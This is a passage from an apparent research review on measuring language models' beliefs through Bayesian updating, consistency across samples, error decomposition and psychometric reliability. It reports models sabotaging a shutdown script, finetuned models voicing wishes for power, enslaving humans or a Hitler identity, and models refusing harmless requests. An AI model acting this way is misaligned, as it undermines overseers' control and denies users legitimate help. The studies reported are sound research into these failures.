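The head is nine times as likely if the coin favours heads as if it favours tails, so the Bayesian's credence in a heads bias rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the new predicted probability of heads is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The samples' mean prediction stays at 0.5 because neither the predictions nor the share of samples making each one has changed.

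The result is different if the model generates the tosses itself. Suppose each sample picks one of the two biases in its reasoning and then writes out a series of imaginary tosses. Among samples whose first toss is a head, 90% picked the 0.9 bias, so the second toss is a head 82% of the time. Taken together, the sequences are exchangeable and have the martingale property, although no sample changes the bias it picked. The apparent updating comes entirely from selecting the samples that began with a head.

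Tests that let a model continue its own output and then average over the continuations could therefore count a divided model as Bayesian. Outside evidence reveals more, because every sample has to respond to the same toss. It also helps to look within each sample before averaging, as it does when testing whether static probability judgments are coherent.

### Updates that disagree with the model's own numbers

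Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, tested whether models' revised credences follow from their other credences. They call a model's deviation from a Bayesian update the information processing gap. According to Filbry and colleagues, the model gives a prior for each of four hypotheses and the probability of the evidence under each, and the researchers multiply the two to find the posterior the model should reach.

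Suppose a model gives a machine a 50% chance of being faulty, and gives the chance of a rattle as 80% for a faulty machine and 20% for a sound one. By Bayes' rule, these answers imply an 80% chance of a fault once a rattle is heard, so an answer of 60% would be inconsistent with them. But if rattles actually occur in 60% of faulty machines and 40% of sound ones, 60% is correct and the consistent answer of 80% is too high.

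Chen and colleagues compared several ways for models to take in evidence and found that some gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others appeared to rely on a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often performed better than exact Bayesian ones. Chen and colleagues infer that some of the models' probabilities about the world are wrong, so reasoning consistently from them carries the errors forward.

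A large gap therefore does not mean that an answer is inaccurate. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) makes the general point that information loss of this kind measures coherence with a given prior and likelihood, not closeness to the truth. The gap also leaves it unclear which numbers represent the model's beliefs. If the revised credence is more accurate than anything that follows from the stated prior and likelihoods, it presumably reflects knowledge that those figures leave out.

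Errors can also have a consistent direction. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, reasoning models inferred more from new data than a rational agent would. Their estimated beliefs changed most at the first step, which seems to have overwritten most of their prior beliefs.

### Repeated answers within one context

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They asked a model to write a long series of answers to the same question in one context, and recorded the probability it assigned to each option before every answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim and colleagues compare the drift to a warm-up period and suggest that the model has a coherent belief that it cannot access immediately.

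The accuracy figures make this interpretation doubtful. On one set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but the answer frequencies from its long series were right only 50% of the time. If the series revealed the model's real beliefs, those beliefs were much less accurate than its direct answers. Starting each series with five answers the model had generated independently reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78%.

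Copying could also produce the stability. Suppose a model answers a two-option question repeatedly and tends to copy the answers already in its context, choosing an option with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) if that option appeared in k of its n earlier answers. This is the ideal Bayesian's formula for a coin, so the series of answers is exchangeable and has the martingale property. But the model's earlier answers, unlike coin tosses, provide no new evidence about the question.

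Kim and colleagues treat the martingale property as necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference, and they found that reducing drift did not always improve calibration. On the common-sense questions, adding the five starting answers reduced the drift but raised the calibration error from 0.13 to 0.20. When the model was also trained to match its early probabilities to its later ones, the error fell to 0.07, compared with 0.11 for direct questions.

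### Equal answers with different resistance to evidence

Two believers can give the same answer but respond very differently to new evidence. Someone who has seen one head in two tosses and someone who has seen 20 in 40 both give heads a probability of 0.5 under the ideal Bayesian's formula. One more head moves the first person to 0.6 but the second only to 0.51. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, distinguish a belief's content, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations it is equivalent to. They measured weight by adding 16 new tosses to a prompt and comparing the influence of the old evidence with that of the new. If the old evidence has four times as much influence, the belief's weight is 64 tosses.

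An ideal Bayesian would treat a list of 64 tosses and a sentence giving the numbers of heads and tails in it as the same evidence, but the nine open-weight models that Li and colleagues tested did not. They gave the list as much weight as 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model and the question, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest, with 8 billion.

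In the six models that they ran themselves, they also took lists and summaries that led to nearly the same estimate and added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of these models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a list. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after a list, and only in Qwen3-32B did it move about the same distance after both. Neither a single answer nor an average over thousands would have revealed these differences before the new tosses were added.

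How the model is asked also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a list of past tosses strongly affected the probability of heads as the next word, while a stated rate hardly affected it. The model's explicit estimate of the coin's bias showed the opposite pattern. This helps explain why a stated bias did not affect the base models tested by Gupta and colleagues, who looked only at next-word probabilities.

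Li and colleagues propose that the models work out each answer by rereading the text, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. They tested this by writing a belief directly into the models' internal state. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the inserted belief changed the prediction and survived a neutral passage about a library, but 16 new tosses mostly erased it, which fits the proposal because the models had no text behind that belief to reread. Qwen3.8-27B kept an inserted belief about as well as an ordinary one, so the account may not apply to every design.

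Written reasoning largely removed the problem. When three of the open-weight models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. With this reasoning, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether the tosses were summarized or listed. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list. If the counts exist only in the text, the weight of the belief belongs to the instance that contains that text, and a fresh sample has to reconstruct it.

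### Bayesian answers and the steps beneath them

The strongest evidence that single answers can be Bayesian also comes from models that reason. Filbry and colleagues built an artificial laboratory in which a model must identify a protein from a series of measurements. For each test, a program invents the protein classes, the measurements and their names, so the model cannot recall the answers. The experimenters supply the prior. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly in the simpler version of the task and remained consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

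This result doesn't depend on averaging, so the claim that models are Bayesian only on average understates what such systems can do. However, the task supplies what the calculation requires. A student can work out the right posterior in an exam about imaginary proteins without believing that any of them exist. The result shows that a model can update correctly when a problem requires it, but not whether it revises its own opinions in the same way.

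Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied the internal workings of models that answer without written reasoning. In each of the task's five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which the user preferred, so it can gradually infer how much the user cares about price, duration, stops and departure time. They compared two versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that Qiu and colleagues had trained in earlier work, one on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes, and the other on the user's true choices. The version with Bayesian training matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the other version did so 69% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

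Tsvilodub and colleagues then set four increasingly strict requirements. A model should act like a Bayesian, represent the beliefs that Bayes' rule prescribes, use those beliefs when it chooses, and turn them into a choice in the right way. Both versions met the first two, though the version with Bayesian training did so more fully. To test the third, the researchers inserted a belief about the user into the model's internal state and checked whether its recommendations changed when an ideal assistant's would. The version with Bayesian training scored 0.77. The other scored 0.52, close to chance, so the beliefs it represented about the user had little effect on its recommendations.

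For the last requirement, they extracted each model's beliefs and gave them to a program that calculates the best flight. Using the beliefs of the version with Bayesian training, the program matched the ideal assistant 86% of the time, barely more often than the model itself did (84%). Using the other version's beliefs, the program matched it 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model itself. The model with Bayesian training was therefore using nearly all the information it represented, while the other left some of it unused. Their recommendations alone could not have shown this difference.

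Even the better model did not seem to update round by round. When the researchers restricted the flow of information so that the model had to pass a belief from each round to the next, its score fell from 84% to 56%. When the model could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once, its score fell less, to 68%. Both restrictions lowered the score, but the smaller drop suggests that the model does something closer to the rereading that Li and colleagues propose than to storing and revising a belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian training makes a model as Bayesian as its beliefs allow, "but not a genuine Bayesian decision maker".

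## When samples contradict one another

If a model tells one user that driving home after four beers is fine and tells another to call a taxi, it is hard to say which it believes, even if it updates its probabilities well when shown coin tosses. But many differences between samples are harmless, so a researcher needs to know which kind the samples show.

### Wording, answers and contradictions

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) defines two responses as incompatible if "no single agent could sincerely stand behind both", and a model as incoherent on a question to the extent that its samples are incompatible. "You're fine to drive" and "You must not drive" are incompatible because they contradict each other. Samples can also differ without being incompatible. "Call a taxi" and "Please get a lift home" differ only in wording, and if one sample recommends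 *Emma* as a good novel and another recommends *Dracula*, one person could honestly give both answers. Incoherence in this sense concerns statements made in separate samples, rather than credences that break the probability axioms or preferences that fit no ordering.

A model can be uncertain without contradicting itself. If it has a credence of 0.7 that a bridge was open in 1890, it could answer "probably" in every sample. It would have to contradict itself only if the question required a "yes" or "no" and it chose at random. Open-ended questions are therefore a fairer test of coherence.

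### Questions with more than one reading

A model with stable beliefs can give different answers to an ambiguous question. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) give the example "When did the series The Office end?", which could mean the British series or the American one. Suppose 60 of 100 samples give the American series' end date and 40 give the British one's. The entropy of the answers is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67 nats. If the researcher names the series in the prompt and all the samples then agree, the entropy falls to zero, which means ambiguity explained all of the variation.

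Several existing methods measure ambiguity by this fall in entropy, but Nahum and colleagues proved that it can mislead in both directions. A model that has learned only the American date might give it for both series, hiding the ambiguity. A model sensitive to phrasing might answer differently when two clarifications mean the same thing, exaggerating it. Counting the distinct readings of a question, without looking at the answers, detected ambiguous questions slightly better than the method based on answers, scoring 63.3 versus 60.9 on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection 100. Neither method is reliable enough to decide whether a particular question is clear.

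Agreement between samples doesn't show that a question was clear. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models can answer an ambiguous question consistently based on an arbitrary reading of it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that larger, more capable models tend to produce more of the valid answers to such questions. A capable model's answers may therefore vary more because they include more of the valid ones.

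Ambiguous instructions can also make a model appear to have a dangerous goal. Schlatter and colleagues gave reasoning models a series of problems to solve and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. According to Graham and colleagues, Rajamanoharan and Nanda later showed that the resistance largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over solving the problems.

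Rewriting an instruction is a direct way to test for ambiguity. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had models attempt computer tasks three times each, then rewrote the instructions to state exactly what counted as success. The share of tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded all three times rose from 45% to 58%. Its success rate on a single attempt also rose, from 58% to 68%, so part of the gain came from better accuracy. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the chance that all three attempts succeeded, given that a randomly chosen one did. This rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but stayed at about 70% for Kimi 2.5. Unclear instructions were one cause of the inconsistency, but far from the only one.

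### Questions on which a model has no preference

A model can also contradict itself without having incoherent preferences if it is indifferent between the options. A person choosing between two identical cups may pick the left one today and the right one tomorrow without having changed their mind. Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between saving the lives of people from different countries. A model that valued the lives equally would still have to name a country, and its choice could depend on a weak association with a country's name. Graham and colleagues suggest that indifference explains some of the variation in such choices, since GPT-4o always chose a neutral option when Khan and colleagues offered one.

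### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used variation between answers to study how AI systems fail. They wanted to know whether failures look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like a series of unrelated blunders. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how far individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error across a set of questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 if none of its error is systematic.

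Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence on science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), programming tasks (SWE-bench) and multiple-choice questions about attitudes to topics such as survival. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open-weight Qwen3 models, and added Gemma 3 and Llama 3 to study the effect of size. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. On GPQA and MMLU, they used ten prompts with different worked examples and sampled three answers per prompt, so part of the variance comes from differences between the prompts.

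Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning and, in programming tasks, with the number of actions they took. Questions that need long reasoning are harder, so Hägele and colleagues compared long and short answers to the same question. On GPQA, the longer half of the answers had much higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. A model might reason for longer because it has already reached conflicting conclusions, so this doesn't show that long reasoning causes error-incoherence. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models.

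The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions and somewhat higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though this rise was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance. However, these models ran at temperature 0 from thousands of starting points, so the variance was between starting points rather than between repeated answers to one prompt.

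### Why an accurate model can score as incoherent

Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and a researcher scores each right answer 1 and each wrong answer 0. The target is 1 and the model's average score is p, so

squared error = p × 0² + (1 − p) × 1² = 1 − p
bias² = (1 − p)²
variance = p(1 − p)
variance share = p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p

The error-incoherence is simply the model's accuracy on the question:

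| Accuracy | Squared error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Chance that two samples disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 18% |

A model that is right 90% of the time is as consistent as one that is wrong 90% of the time, but its error-incoherence is nine times as high. The online critique *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes the same objection with two extreme cases. An almost perfect model could score as highly incoherent because its few errors were random, while a broken model that always gave the same output would score as perfectly coherent.

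In the yes-or-no case, error-incoherence equals the chance that a fresh sample would be right after a first one was wrong, which is useful to an engineer deciding whether to run a failed task again. Hägele and colleagues say explicitly that a model can make fewer errors and still have higher error-incoherence, because they are measuring the kind of error and not its frequency. A high score does not by itself mean that the model's behaviour as a whole is inconsistent.

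Averaging also changes the score. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers divided the variance by the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. In the last row of the table, averaging nine answers would reduce the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the error-incoherence from 90% to 50%, so the average would look more systematic than any single answer.

### How far the limitation reaches

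The yes-or-no calculation applies exactly to the programming tasks, where each unit test either passes or fails and Hägele and colleagues used squared error. For multiple-choice questions, they also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all the options. If a model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options in a four-option question, its error-incoherence is (1 + 2p)/3, which also rises with accuracy, p. They did not compute error-incoherence from a count of right and wrong answers.

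Their main measure for multiple-choice questions uses logarithms, and there the effect is more abrupt. Graham and colleagues show that when each answer is a single letter and the most common letter is correct, almost all of the error counts as variance. Higher scores mean less coherence. In their example, a model that is right in eight of nine samples scores 1.000, while a model that gives the same wrong answer in eight of nine scores 0.125. A model that divides its answers equally between three options scores 0.940, so it counts as more coherent than the first model.

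The calculation doesn't apply directly to the main results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini on the science questions, because those models gave a probability for every option. A model that assigned the right option 0.7 in every sample would make an error each time but have no variance. Higher accuracy also doesn't always raise error-incoherence over a set of questions. A model that is right half the time on each of two questions has an error-incoherence of 50%. A model that is always right on the first question and right 20% of the time on the second is more accurate, at 60%, but has an error-incoherence of 20%.

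The finding about reasoning length holds up best. Accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer, which by the yes-or-no calculation would tend to lower error-incoherence, but error-incoherence rose. The finding about size is less secure because larger models are more accurate. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the original answers from Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures: entropy, the chance that two samples disagree, the share of samples that differ from the most common answer, and how often a model errs on questions it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family. They found the same on GPQA.

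These alternatives don't settle whether larger models are more coherent, because they also depend on accuracy. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, two samples disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which falls automatically as p rises above 50%. The reanalysis does show that the same answers can support opposite conclusions about the effect of model size. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and the result for long tasks as their most robust.

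Hägele and colleagues also infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal. The evidence for this is indirect. A model that gives a different wrong answer to a physics question each time has no fixed wrong belief about the answer, but someone who was guessing would do the same, whatever their goals. The questions about survival are more relevant. On one about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options in almost every sample, although they chose this example because its variance was among the highest. With only two options, indifference could also explain the switching.

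### Contradictions on clear questions

To try to exclude both innocent causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that a competent reader should understand in only one way, and whose answers are either important or clear-cut. One asks whether it is okay to keep the $200 in a lost wallet and post the wallet back to its owner. Another asks what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself to servers its developers did not control. The model can answer in its own words, so it can say that a question is unclear or that it has no preference. If it says so every time, that counts as one consistent position.

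They collected 20 samples per question from each model. Claude Opus 4.8 then acted as the judge, reading all 20 together and sorting them into groups so that answers in different groups were incompatible. If pₖ is the share of samples in group k, the spread is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

and e^H is the effective number of positions. Twenty compatible answers give H = 0 and one position. An even split between two positions gives H = 0.69 and an effective number of 2. A single dissenter among 20 gives 0.20 and 1.22.

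The 16 chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which ranged from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, had an average entropy of 0.06 nats, or about 1.06 effective positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions. The same average could come from an even split on about 9% of the questions, or from one answer contradicting the other 19 on about 30% of them.

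Graham and colleagues checked the judge by having it sort the same answers again in a different order. It gave the same verdict 92% of the time on whether a set contained more than one position, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with it equally often. The judge also correctly sorted all 87 artificial sets with known groupings, including sets with one dissenting answer among 20. A program that grouped answers by text similarity split 95% of the sets that the judge had split, but this is weak support because the program split sets far too readily, into 6.3 groups on average compared with the judge's 1.5. These checks show that the judge is stable, but they do less to show that it identifies contradictions correctly, since both judges are Claude models working from the same instructions.

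Graham and colleagues designed the test to flag only glaring incoherence, so it misses milder cases, and they say that a low score does not prove that a model is coherent. Twenty samples will also miss most rare contradictions. If a model contradicts its usual answer once in 100 samples, the chance of seeing this in 20 is only 18%. The questions also favour commercial assistants, because their developers train them to give firm answers on many of the same subjects. A consistent answer could therefore come from a trained habit.

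### Models finetuned on narrow data

The models that failed the test had undergone finetuning, further training on a smaller set of examples. Researchers finetune models on narrow, harmful material to create misaligned systems they can study. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Its answers then also included violent advice and claims that AI should enslave humans, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment.

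Graham and colleagues found that finetuning GPT-4.1 increased the average spread of its positions on a question by 0.10 to 0.85 nats, depending on the finetuned version. The version trained on insecure code reached 0.89 nats, equivalent to about 2.4 equally common positions per question. When they asked it "Who are you?" 20 times, it gave five incompatible identities, whereas the original GPT-4.1 gave the same identity every time.

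Most of this scatter occurred even when the prompt's framing stayed the same. In a second test, Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions in three ways, for instance with a tip, with a threat and neutrally. Wherever the spread was appreciable, the part found among samples with the same framing was several times larger than the part associated with the framing. The insecure-code model contradicted itself on all 20 questions, while every chat model held one position on at least 17.

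Lost ability might explain some of the contradictions, but it cannot explain all of them. The insecure-code model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 94% to 78%, but other finetuned models contradicted themselves without losing any mathematical ability. Adding written reasoning to the training examples reduced the spread but left it well above that of the chat models. In models trained on politically slanted answers about economics, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data brought the spread back to normal. This suggests that narrow training was part of the problem, though Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials.

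In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four models play 100 characters and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. After training on insecure code, a measure of how consistent the repeated ratings were fell by 75% on average. It also fell by 60% after training on secure code, the control, so much of the instability came from finetuning itself. But the control mostly made the models vary slightly around an answer, while insecure-code training more often changed the answer. After secure-code training, about 70% of disagreements between repeated ratings spanned only one point. After insecure-code training, between 49% and 74% spanned two points or more, depending on the model.

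### What scatter can establish

Variation in a model's answers is evidence against a stable belief only if a model with that belief would be unlikely to vary in that way. A model with stable beliefs might well give two dates for *The Office* or name different countries in a forced choice, so variation on such questions is hardly evidence. But it would be very unlikely to recommend emergency care in one sample and advise against it in another. Contradictions on clear, high-stakes questions are therefore evidence that the model has no stable belief on the matter. The model may still have beliefs about other matters, and a single instance may still hold a belief while it answers.

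### What a rate of misaligned answers leaves out

Researchers usually describe a misaligned model by its average rate of bad answers. Betley and colleagues report misaligned responses in roughly 20% of cases for GPT-4o trained on insecure code and about 50% for GPT-4.1. Suppose two models each give misaligned answers half the time on a set of ten questions. The first gives them to the same five questions in every sample and always expresses the same wish for power. The second gives them in half the samples on every question, and its claims vary between wanting power, being a dead dictator, and breaking rules to save lives. Their average rates are the same, but only the first model's answers could describe a single stable disposition.

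Finetuned models can contradict themselves from one sample to the next. The insecure-code model told Graham and colleagues in one sample that it always strove for maximum power and influence, and in another that it wanted to make the world a better place, no matter what it took. Another model had learned harmless facts that together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. When asked who it was, it often answered as Hitler, but it was equally likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?". This suggests that the model brings up Hitler whenever someone's identity is in question, although a count of its answers to the first question alone would suggest that it had adopted an identity.

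Resampling one question at a time can also miss contradictions. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) finetuned a Qwen model separately on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version 350 questions ten times. For the versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, 87% to 93% of the questions drew at least one harmful answer. For those trained on bad legal and security advice, the shares were 92% and 97%. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. The medical, financial and sports versions chose the misaligned system in at least 96% of runs, while the legal and security versions chose the aligned one every time.

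The legal and security versions never changed their answer to that question, so they would pass a resampling test on it. But what they consistently said about themselves conflicted with what they did when users asked for advice, and a researcher can find that conflict only by comparing answers to different questions.

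## Reliable averages and the search for one underlying belief

Psychologists call a measure reliable if repeating it gives nearly the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a finetuned model describes itself as aligned every time but still gives harmful advice, its answer is reliable but a poor guide to its behaviour. Averaging over enough samples makes almost any answer reliable. Showing that the average measures a belief requires more evidence, because a belief should also show up in answers to other questions.

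### True scores and a respondent without a memory

Classical test theory, the most widely used account of measurement in psychology, divides every observed score X into a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The idea comes from astronomers, who measured a planet's position several times, got slightly different figures, and took the mean as its position, assuming that the errors would cancel in the long run. Psychologists can't measure opinions this way, because people remember their earlier answers, learn and get tired. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 book gave the theory its best-known form, therefore relied on a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, wipes his memory, and asks again, many times. Mr Brown isn't sure what he thinks, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. If yes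 counts as 1 and no as 0, his true score is the mean of his answers, which is the share that are yes.

A researcher can actually carry out this experiment with a language model, since a fresh sample has no trace of earlier answers. The 70% figure in the opening case is an estimate of the model's true score on that question. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) likewise treats independent runs of one prompt as the direct counterpart of retesting a person. But error in a person's answers comes from mood and fatigue, while error in a model's comes from random sampling, small inconsistencies in computer arithmetic and unannounced updates to the model.

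The psychologist Denny Borsboom objects that, under Lord and Novick's definition, a true score exists for any test. Astronomers assumed that their errors averaged zero, and a badly aligned telescope would make that assumption false. But if the true score is defined as the mean, the errors average zero by definition and no data could show otherwise. Borsboom imagines a test that asks people whether they would like to be a military leader, gives them an arithmetic problem, and asks whether they are over six feet tall. It then adds up their answers and multiplies the total by the number of letters in their name. Everyone has a true score on this test, and the test would probably be very reliable, but it measures nothing of interest. A language model would likewise have a true score on a meaningless question, such as how honest Tuesdays are on a scale from 0 to 100.

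Even when a test measures something real, the true score can differ from the correct value. Suppose a test for Alzheimer's disease detects 80% of the patients who have it and misses the rest by chance. The correct value for a patient with the disease is 1, but that patient's true score is 0.8. Similarly, a model might be certain that a bridge was open in 1890 and still write the wrong word in 30% of its samples. Its true score would be 0.7, even though its credence was 1.

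### How averaging raises reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences between true scores. For one answer to each of a set of questions, it is

r = variance of T / (variance of T + variance of E)

Averaging n independent answers to each question leaves the true scores as they were and divides the error variance by n. Rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

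reliability of the mean = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose a single answer has a reliability of 0.1, meaning nine-tenths of the variance is noise. The mean of 50 answers then has a reliability of 50 × 0.1 / (1 + 49 × 0.1) = 5/5.9, or about 0.85.

| Answers averaged | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Reliability is also the expected correlation between two repetitions of the same measurement. If two researchers each collected one answer per question from the same model, their results would correlate at only 0.1, and they might conclude that the model had no settled views. If they each averaged 50 answers per question instead, the correlation would rise to 0.85, and they might conclude that it did have settled views. As long as r is above zero, a researcher can reach any reliability short of 1 by taking more samples,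 so a high figure means little unless the reader knows how many answers were averaged.

Reliability also depends on the choice of questions. If the true scores in the example have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 9, the reliability of a single answer is 0.1. A more varied set of questions, with a true-score variance of 9, would raise it to 0.5 even if the model answered each question as erratically as before.

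### Reliable questionnaires that do not predict behaviour

Reliability limits validity because errors in two measures weaken the observed correlation between them, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains. The highest observable correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If a single answer has a reliability of 0.1, its correlation with a perfectly measured behaviour cannot be expected to exceed √0.1, or 0.32. Averaging 50 such answers increases the reliability to about 0.85 and the limit to √0.85, or 0.92, but the actual correlation can still be zero.

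Models' answers to personality questionnaires can be much more reliable than they are valid. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), models' answers were highly repeatable, and one model's profiles resembled each other much more than they resembled another model's. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) checked whether such profiles predict what models do. They first gave six base models and their assistant versions questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits and on self-regulation. Training as an assistant reduced the variability of the Big Five scores by 40% and of the self-regulation scores by 45%.

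Twelve assistant models then completed tasks adapted from psychology. One was a card game that measured how much risk a model would take. In another, the model answered a moral dilemma, was told that the user disagreed, and could change its answer. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction expected from research on people, where chance would give 50%. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly increased the agreeableness it reported but had little effect on how often it gave in to the user. The largest Qwen model did better than the rest, with 82% of its associations in the expected direction.

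One possible defence is that psychologists designed these traits for people, and models may differ from one another in other ways. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) therefore wrote 300 questionnaire items about habits typical of models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Contreras found five traits in the averages, each with a reliability of at least 0.93. Contreras also collected the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a selection of them on the same traits.

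The models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation could have reached about 0.78 but was −0.14. Wordiness was a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is fairly good, because people's ratings of wordiness had a reliability of only 0.31, which limits the observable correlation to about 0.56. With 25 models, the correlations for single traits are imprecise, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the average is 0.18. The questionnaire may reliably measure only how a model fills in that kind of questionnaire. When Contreras replaced the rating scales with short scenarios about the same habits, the models' new ranking was unrelated to the original one.

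### Testing a stated probability against decisions

A latent variable is supposed to explain several kinds of answer at once, so unlike a true score on one prompt, it predicts something about the answers to other prompts, and those predictions can be wrong. If a model believes that a patient is probably ill, the belief should affect the probability it states, the diagnosis it makes and the bets it accepts.

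Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, worked out what this requires of a stated probability. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate context, they asked the same model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They also knew which patients were really ill. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decisions, two conditions must hold:

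1. Among patients with the same stated probability, the decision gives no further information about who is ill.
2. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill.

To see how the first condition can fail, suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of heart disease and diagnoses it in 50 of them. If 20 of those 50 have the disease but only 10 of the other 50 do, the model must have used information in its diagnoses that its 30% estimates didn't reflect.

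Yamin and colleagues proved that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient for the model's decisions to match those of some nearly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. "Nearly rational" includes agents who choose partly at random. They did not have to assume anything about how the model values the different outcomes. The first condition alone is very weak, because someone who states random numbers and acts at random would meet it. Meeting both conditions still doesn't prove that the model holds the belief, since a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could meet them too.

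They tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and two reasoning settings of GPT-5 on four diagnosis tasks. The first condition failed in all 16 combinations of model and task, but often by a small margin. Using the model's decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the others. The second condition held strictly in nine combinations, clearly failed in one, and was in between in the other six.

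A model can fail the first condition and still have a belief, because a stated probability is a noisy measurement of that belief. If a model with a credence of 0.3 gives 20% in one sample and 40% in another, its decision in a third sample can provide information about the credence that neither stated probability does. A fairer test would infer the belief from many answers and treat each as imperfect.

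### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder built such a test, and its results are the strongest evidence so far that models' answers reflect underlying beliefs. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, a model reads a patient's profile and considers whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf and considers whether a particular player is the hidden enemy. In the third, it reads about a social science experiment and considers which of two conditions produced the higher average result.

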